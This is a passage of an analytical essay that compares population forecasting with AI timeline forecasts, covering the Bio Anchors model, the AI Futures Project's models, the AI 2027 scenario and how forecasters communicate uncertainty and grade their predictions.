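More complicated methods have also had trouble beating very simple ones. Christina Bohk-Ewald, Peng Li and Mikko Myrskylä tested 20 major methods, with 162 variants, for predicting how many children women of childbearing age would eventually have. Their simplest benchmark assumes that birth rates at every age will stay at their current levels. If 30-year-old women have had 0.9 children on average, and this year's rates at older ages add up to another 0.7, it predicts that they will eventually have an average of 1.6.

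Only four methods were consistently more accurate than assuming the rates would stay constant. Among those four, complex Bayesian models were no more accurate than simple extrapolation. In an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2018), the researchers said that accuracy had not improved continuously as new methods appeared. They recommended that anyone proposing a method first check whether it is more accurate than constant rates or simple extrapolation.

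The test shows that a realistic-looking model can be less accurate than a crude one, as can happen when forecasters must estimate many parameters from a short record. The test somewhat favours simple methods, because many of the children are already born when the forecast begins, and it cannot show which model will best predict births in 2100.

### Biological anchors

For the 2020 forecast of human-level AI, Cotra estimated the computation needed from several "biological anchors". Besides the computing that a human brain does, these included all the computing done by animals' brains during evolution. Cotra then estimated how fast the available computation would grow. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

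years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later data. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 version of the forecast, expected effective computation, which counts both additional computing and better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

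Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. The table shows how this difference changes the forecast date if AI needs a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which is roughly the gap in Cotra's model. It assumes constant growth, so the dates are illustrations, not Cotra's published results.

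| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 times | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 | About 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 | About 2032 |

Correcting one input brings the date forward by more than eight years, but correcting the rest adds only about a year and a half. The full models behave similarly. Davidson's version had a median of 2043, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it gives 2030 with the newer figures.

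Critics of the forecast focused much of their effort on the biological anchors, which mattered less than the error in algorithmic progress. At the original growth rate, an anchor ten times too high delays the forecast date by under two years. Even one a thousand times too high delays it by about five and a half years, a shorter delay than that error caused.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which used six data points and found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this rate because progress on a narrow benchmark might be faster than progress towards human-level AI. Later research found that gains were faster on harder tasks, so the adjustment went in the wrong direction.

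The original forecast also gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using a range for each input would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on algorithmic progress.

We can't yet tell whether the new date of 2030 is more accurate, because such AI does not exist. The date also depends on how the target is defined. Cold Takes, a blog that summarised Cotra's method, described the target as AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly because automating AI research alone now seemed enough to set off rapid change, so the revision reflected a lower requirement as well as updated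 evidence.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a newer model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The model estimates how much effective computation this requires and when companies will have it. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research that makes later AI possible.

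How much AI will speed up research is an important source of disagreement between models. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up before that point.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

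The doubling time matters more than the requirement here. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, so shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The full model is more complicated, because progress speeds up as AI does more of the research.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

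months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The table shows the results of changing one estimate at a time, counting from August 2026.

| Change | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
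| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Even estimates of the starting uplift from AI differ. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which the AI Futures Project thinks is probably an overestimate. The choice between these two estimates alone moves the forecast dates by 20 months, in a forecast that looks only about two years ahead.

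### When averaging helps

If nobody knows which model is best, a forecaster can average several. Shang and Booth, in *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, averaged six fertility models using data for 17 countries, weighting each model by its past accuracy. Averaging improved the accuracy of central forecasts by 4% to 23%. Equal weights also did well for longer forecasts, so forecasters do not always need to work out which model to trust more.

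Averaging works because models make different mistakes, which partly cancel, as countries' errors do in a world total. Averaging six equally accurate models cuts the typical error by 59% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The gains that Shang and Booth found are consistent with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

The AI Futures Project now combines three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. The methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is reasonable because revenue and coding speed are different kinds of evidence. A flaw in METR's tasks, which the time-horizon method relies on, would not directly change what customers pay.

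But the methods are far from independent. All three feed into the same model of how effective computation grows, and the same people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing some of them. All three forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so their agreement is no evidence about when an Automated Coder would arrive if governments slowed development.

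Two of the forecasters adjusted for factors the model might have left out. Lifland moved the date later, as with the group's earlier model. That model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger kind of AI coder, while Lifland expected it in 2030 and now considers 2030 the better forecast. Brendan Halstead lowered the new model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

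Adding more models of the same kind would do little to reduce these shared errors. If the methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three of them cuts the typical error by 7%, and averaging thirty cuts it by 10%. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging three would cut it by 27%. Someone forecasting AI would therefore gain more from adding one method that relies on different data and assumptions than from adding many versions of the same model.

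## How forecasters communicated uncertainty

People who use a population forecast usually see one main figure, perhaps with a high and a low one, and most of them plan for the main figure. Readers of AI 2027, a widely read scenario, similarly focused on the year in its title, although its authors thought AI would more likely than not take longer.

### Projections that became forecasts

A population projection calculates what would follow from stated assumptions, for example that a country would have 6 million people in 2050 if women had 1.8 children each. Calling the figure a projection rather than a prediction protects its author, because only an arithmetic error can make it wrong. But someone deciding how many hospitals to build needs to know what will probably happen, and normally uses the main projected figure as a prediction.

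Demographers have encouraged people to read projections as forecasts. Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Statistics Norway, point out that people often mistake projections for forecasts, but they also say that the office considers its medium assumptions the most plausible. Stevenson and colleagues likewise call the assumed birth, death and migration rates demographers' "best guesses", and a calculation from best guesses is a forecast even if its author calls it a projection.

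Keyfitz's 1981 standard was that demographers should warn people how large their errors are likely to be. Calling a figure a "projection" doesn't meet that standard, because users learn that the figure may be wrong but not by how much.

### High and low variants

For decades the UN communicated uncertainty mainly through high and low fertility variants. Many users took these as the limits of what was likely. In 1995 the UN published projections for 212 countries, but the 2005 population fell between the low and high variants in only about 20% of them.

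The National Research Council compared nine earlier sets of UN projection variants with actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The world population fell between the variants about half the time at 5 or 10 years ahead and almost always at 15 years or more. The populations of seven large regions fell between them less than 20% of the time at 5 years and about 40% at 20 years or more. No single probability would have fit the range for both the world and the regions at every time horizon.

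The ranges were too narrow for countries in the short run because the UN varied only fertility. Suppose a country has 20 births a year per 1,000 people and a total fertility rate of 2.5. Raising or lowering fertility by half a child per woman changes births by 20%, or 4 per 1,000 people, and changes the population by about 4% after ten years. But the country forecasts that the council examined were off by 6.9% on average at ten years, partly because of errors in the starting population and migration. For the world, the range becomes wide as the differences build up, because the high variant makes the very unlikely assumption that fertility is above the main projection in every country at once.

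Ranges wide enough to contain the 2005 population in 95% of cases would have run from 10% below the main projection to 11% above it for a country of about a billion people, and from 31% below to 45% above for a country of 100,000.

Population forecasters often complained that users ignored the variants, and some blamed this on users' lack of sophistication. The National Research Council replied that the variants had no consistent probabilistic meaning. Judging by the 1995 projections, users lost little by ignoring them.

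### Old people and workers in Norway

Variants can also make a very uncertain quantity look almost certain. Statistics Norway's 2005 projections put the number of people aged 67 and over in 2050 at 1,095,000 with low population growth and 1,406,000 with high growth, a difference of 28%. But the ratio of those people to people aged 20 to 66, which pension planners use, was 0.409 with low growth and 0.392 with high growth, a difference of only 4%.

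A probabilistic forecast, built from 5,000 simulations of Norway's population, gave a two-thirds interval of 0.31 to 0.44 for the ratio of old people to people of working age. That is between 2.3 and 3.2 people of working age for each old person, whereas the variants implied 2.4 to 2.6. Despite this wider range, the simulations showed a close to zero chance that the ratio would be lower in 2040 than it was at the time, 0.23.

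The forecasters also used the simulations to estimate how much Norway would have to raise its retirement age to keep the ratio at 0.24. The age would have to rise from 67 to about 72 by 2050, with an 80% interval of 69 to 75.

The variants hid the uncertainty about the ratio of old people to workers because of how Statistics Norway combined its assumptions. The low-growth variant had low fertility, low life expectancy and low immigration. Low fertility reduces the number of workers and low life expectancy reduces the number of old people, so the ratio hardly changes. In effect, Statistics Norway assumed that births and lifespans were perfectly correlated, although a country can easily have few births and long lives.

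A rough formula shows how much the correlation matters. If the number of old people is uncertain by ±a, the number of workers by ±b, and the correlation between the two is ρ, the ratio is uncertain by about:

±√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

In the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, the high and low figures were 27% either side of the middle one for the number of old people and 26% for the number of people of working age, but only 3% for the ratio of old people to people of working age. By the standard formula for the uncertainty of a ratio, the errors in the two numbers would have to have a correlation of 0.99 for the range to be that narrow. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be uncertain by 27%, and with no correlation, by 37%.

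A variant that combines extreme assumptions is also much less likely than it looks. Suppose fertility, mortality and migration each have a 2.5% chance of going beyond their high-growth assumption. If the three are independent, the chance that all three do is about 1 in 64,000.

Statistics Norway also publishes a "weak ageing" variant, which combines high fertility and immigration with low life expectancy. It gives a better idea of how far the ratio could fall, but users have to know that they need a different variant for each question.

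### The fertility assumption behind American pensions

The US Social Security system pays pensions mostly from the taxes of current workers, so its finances depend more on the ratio of workers to pensioners than on total population. Its actuaries combine high fertility, high mortality and high immigration in a "low cost" variant, and the reverse in a "high cost" one. This gives a wide range for the ratio but a narrow one for total population, the opposite of the Census Bureau's result. The National Research Council praised the actuaries for calculating the system's finances under every variant, but objected to how both agencies built their variants.

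Social Security's main assumption about fertility has become controversial. In their 2025 report, the program's Trustees assumed that American fertility would rise from about 1.6 children per woman to 1.9 by 2050. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the program's finances separately, expected it to stay at about 1.6. The CBO's central forecast was therefore about the same as the long-run level in the Trustees' pessimistic "high-cost" variant.

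Critics of the Trustees can point out that the UN long expected low fertility to recover and was mostly wrong. The Trustees' best defence is that American fertility was above 2 as recently as 2007 and that some women are only postponing births. The fertility assumption matters because the Trustees look 75 years ahead. With 1.9 children per woman instead of 1.6, births are 19% higher after one generation and 41% higher after two, and most of those children later pay into the system. The Trustees attach no probabilities to their variants, so a member of Congress cannot tell whether the high-cost case is very unlikely or about as likely as the main one.

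### What readers understand

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reviews experiments, most of them about weather, in which people made better decisions with well-calibrated probabilities than with a single forecast, and trusted the forecast more. When the researchers also gave advice on the best decision, people followed it only if they saw the probabilities too. These results suggest that forecasters are wrong when they defend single figures by saying that the public doesn't understand probabilities.

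Wording made a large difference to how well people used forecasts. In one experiment, people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when told the chance of winds above 20 knots, and many more when told the chance of winds below 20 knots, although the information was equivalent.

Raftery cites work by Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn to support reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which give a median forecast and an 80% interval. A 95% interval misses the outcome less often, but it is about 50% wider for a normal distribution, and people may find it too vague to use. Raftery's team showed 80% intervals for temperature on a public weather website and received almost no requests for wider ones.

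Some users need only one number, though it may not be the middle one. The International Whaling Commission wanted to let Inuit communities in the Arctic hunt bowhead whales without shrinking the whale population. Its scientists calculated a probability distribution for the number of whales hunters could safely take. They recommended the 5th percentile as the upper limit, so officials could use that figure and ignore the rest of the distribution.

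If each unit of shortage and each unit of surplus has a fixed cost, the best number to plan for is this percentile:

cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

If a missing school place costs a town four times as much as an empty one, the town should plan for the 80th percentile of the forecast for pupil numbers. The median forecast is best only when the two costs are equal.

These findings may not carry over fully to long-range forecasts. People can learn how far to trust weather forecasts by checking them against the next day's weather, but they cannot yet check an interval for 2100. Raftery also helped develop the UN's method for making probabilistic projections, so he had a stake in its success. He reports that an experimental version of the projections drew about 10,000 downloads a month, which suggests that people were interested in them but does not show that they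 understood them.

### The year in the title

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI. In it, AI becomes good enough at programming in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research, and far surpasses people within about a year. They called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy.

The 2027 date was less of a best guess than it seemed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other authors had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one in five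 chance of progress that fast.

The most likely year and the median year can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 8% chance of reaching some ability by the end of 2026, then a 16% chance of first reaching it in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 76% chance that the ability will arrive after 2027.

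In a detailed scenario, the most likely story may not end on the most likely date. If a scenario has ten successive steps, each with an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year, a writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will tell a story that lasts 30 months. That sequence is more likely than any other, but it has only an 11% chance of happening. The median time is 48 months, because at least two steps will probably be slow.

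In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP *50*), Eli Lifland, another of the authors, said they had tried to give the most likely version of the most important points. He added that it was debatable whether, for the date, this meant the median or the mode (the single most likely value). They had also filled in many other details, he said, knowing that each was unlikely.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the AI 2027 scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Soon afterwards, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in articles by The Guardian, The Independent and others. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median,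 or treated results based on Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's view.

Kokotajlo had moved the date back, but by less than those comparisons implied. His median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Counting from 2027 instead makes the delay look a year longer. The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently. They had also put 2027 in the title, which far more people saw than the post explaining it.

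### From 2027 to 2030 and back

The table shows the date by which each forecaster thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's list. Those for April 2026 apply the shift of about 1.5 years that the project reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
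|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, so readers who saw only the delay that followed missed most of the change. The list also includes reasons for many of the revisions. In July 2025, for example, Lifland moved the date later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. But he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made his two revisions in the first half of 2024.

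The largest recent change came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

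Their main evidence was METR's report that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times and adds METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

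If METR is right, the August model was badly overconfident or the group was unlucky. But the 1.7 depends on a guess, and METR's estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be less than a tenth. The Chinese report included this range and said the 80% was subjective. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, used the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". After the trouble over the first title, they might have expected readers to remember the year rather than the probabilities.

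### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contains many specific predictions, so anyone can check the scenario before the period it covers ends. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

The pace gives a simple way to revise a date:

actual months = months in the scenario ÷ pace

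The scenario's rapid acceleration begins about 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 75%, after 28 months, in August 2027. Both estimates assume that the pace stays constant and that the real world goes through the same stages, only more slowly.

The overall figure averages very uneven results. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was 4% faster than in a typical path from their model, but 34% slower than in the path they had originally published, which contained an error. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories changed the overall figure to 75%,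 but they thought this put too much weight on computing power.

An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. A one-month lag after six months means that events moved at about 83% of the scenario's pace.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They acknowledged that the scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate than the one before it. China had not, as far as they knew, merged its AI projects into one national effort, and their largest error was in how much the public would care about AI. They also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were one of their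 clearest misses. The increase therefore reflects both faster progress and a change in which predictions were counted.

### Who keeps a record

Demographers have been better at preserving old forecasts than at checking their accuracy. The National Research Council and others used old editions of the UN's projections to measure errors over several decades. But Thomas and colleagues note that official forecasters rarely publish regular checks that go beyond the first year or two. Statistics Norway compares its latest projection with new data every year, but it had published few longer evaluations before the one by Thomas and colleagues.

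AI forecasters have started grading themselves sooner than demographers did. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. This openness is admirable, but readers would need to know the probability given to each prediction to tell whether a 48% success rate reflects overconfidence. Todd also graded his figures from March 2025, although he had described them only as a continuation of existing trends. Demographers could have called the same figures projections and declined to grade them.

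The AI Futures Project publishes more of its reasoning than most official demographers do, including dated forecasts, each author's estimates and reasons for most changes. Its record is still harder to use than the UN's, because the group has changed what it forecasts. The UN has projected total population in every edition since 1951, while the AI Futures Project has switched between forecasting a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher, partly because its models improved and partly because attention shifted to later stages.

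In August 2026 it also changed the condition attached to its dates. Until then, some of its forecasters had been predicting what would actually happen, while others had assumed that nothing would deliberately slow AI down. They then agreed to assume the fastest technically feasible progress in all their forecasts. This made the dates clearer but also turned them into projections in the demographers' sense. If governments restrict AI and a date passes without the predicted event, the forecasters can reasonably reply that their condition was not met.
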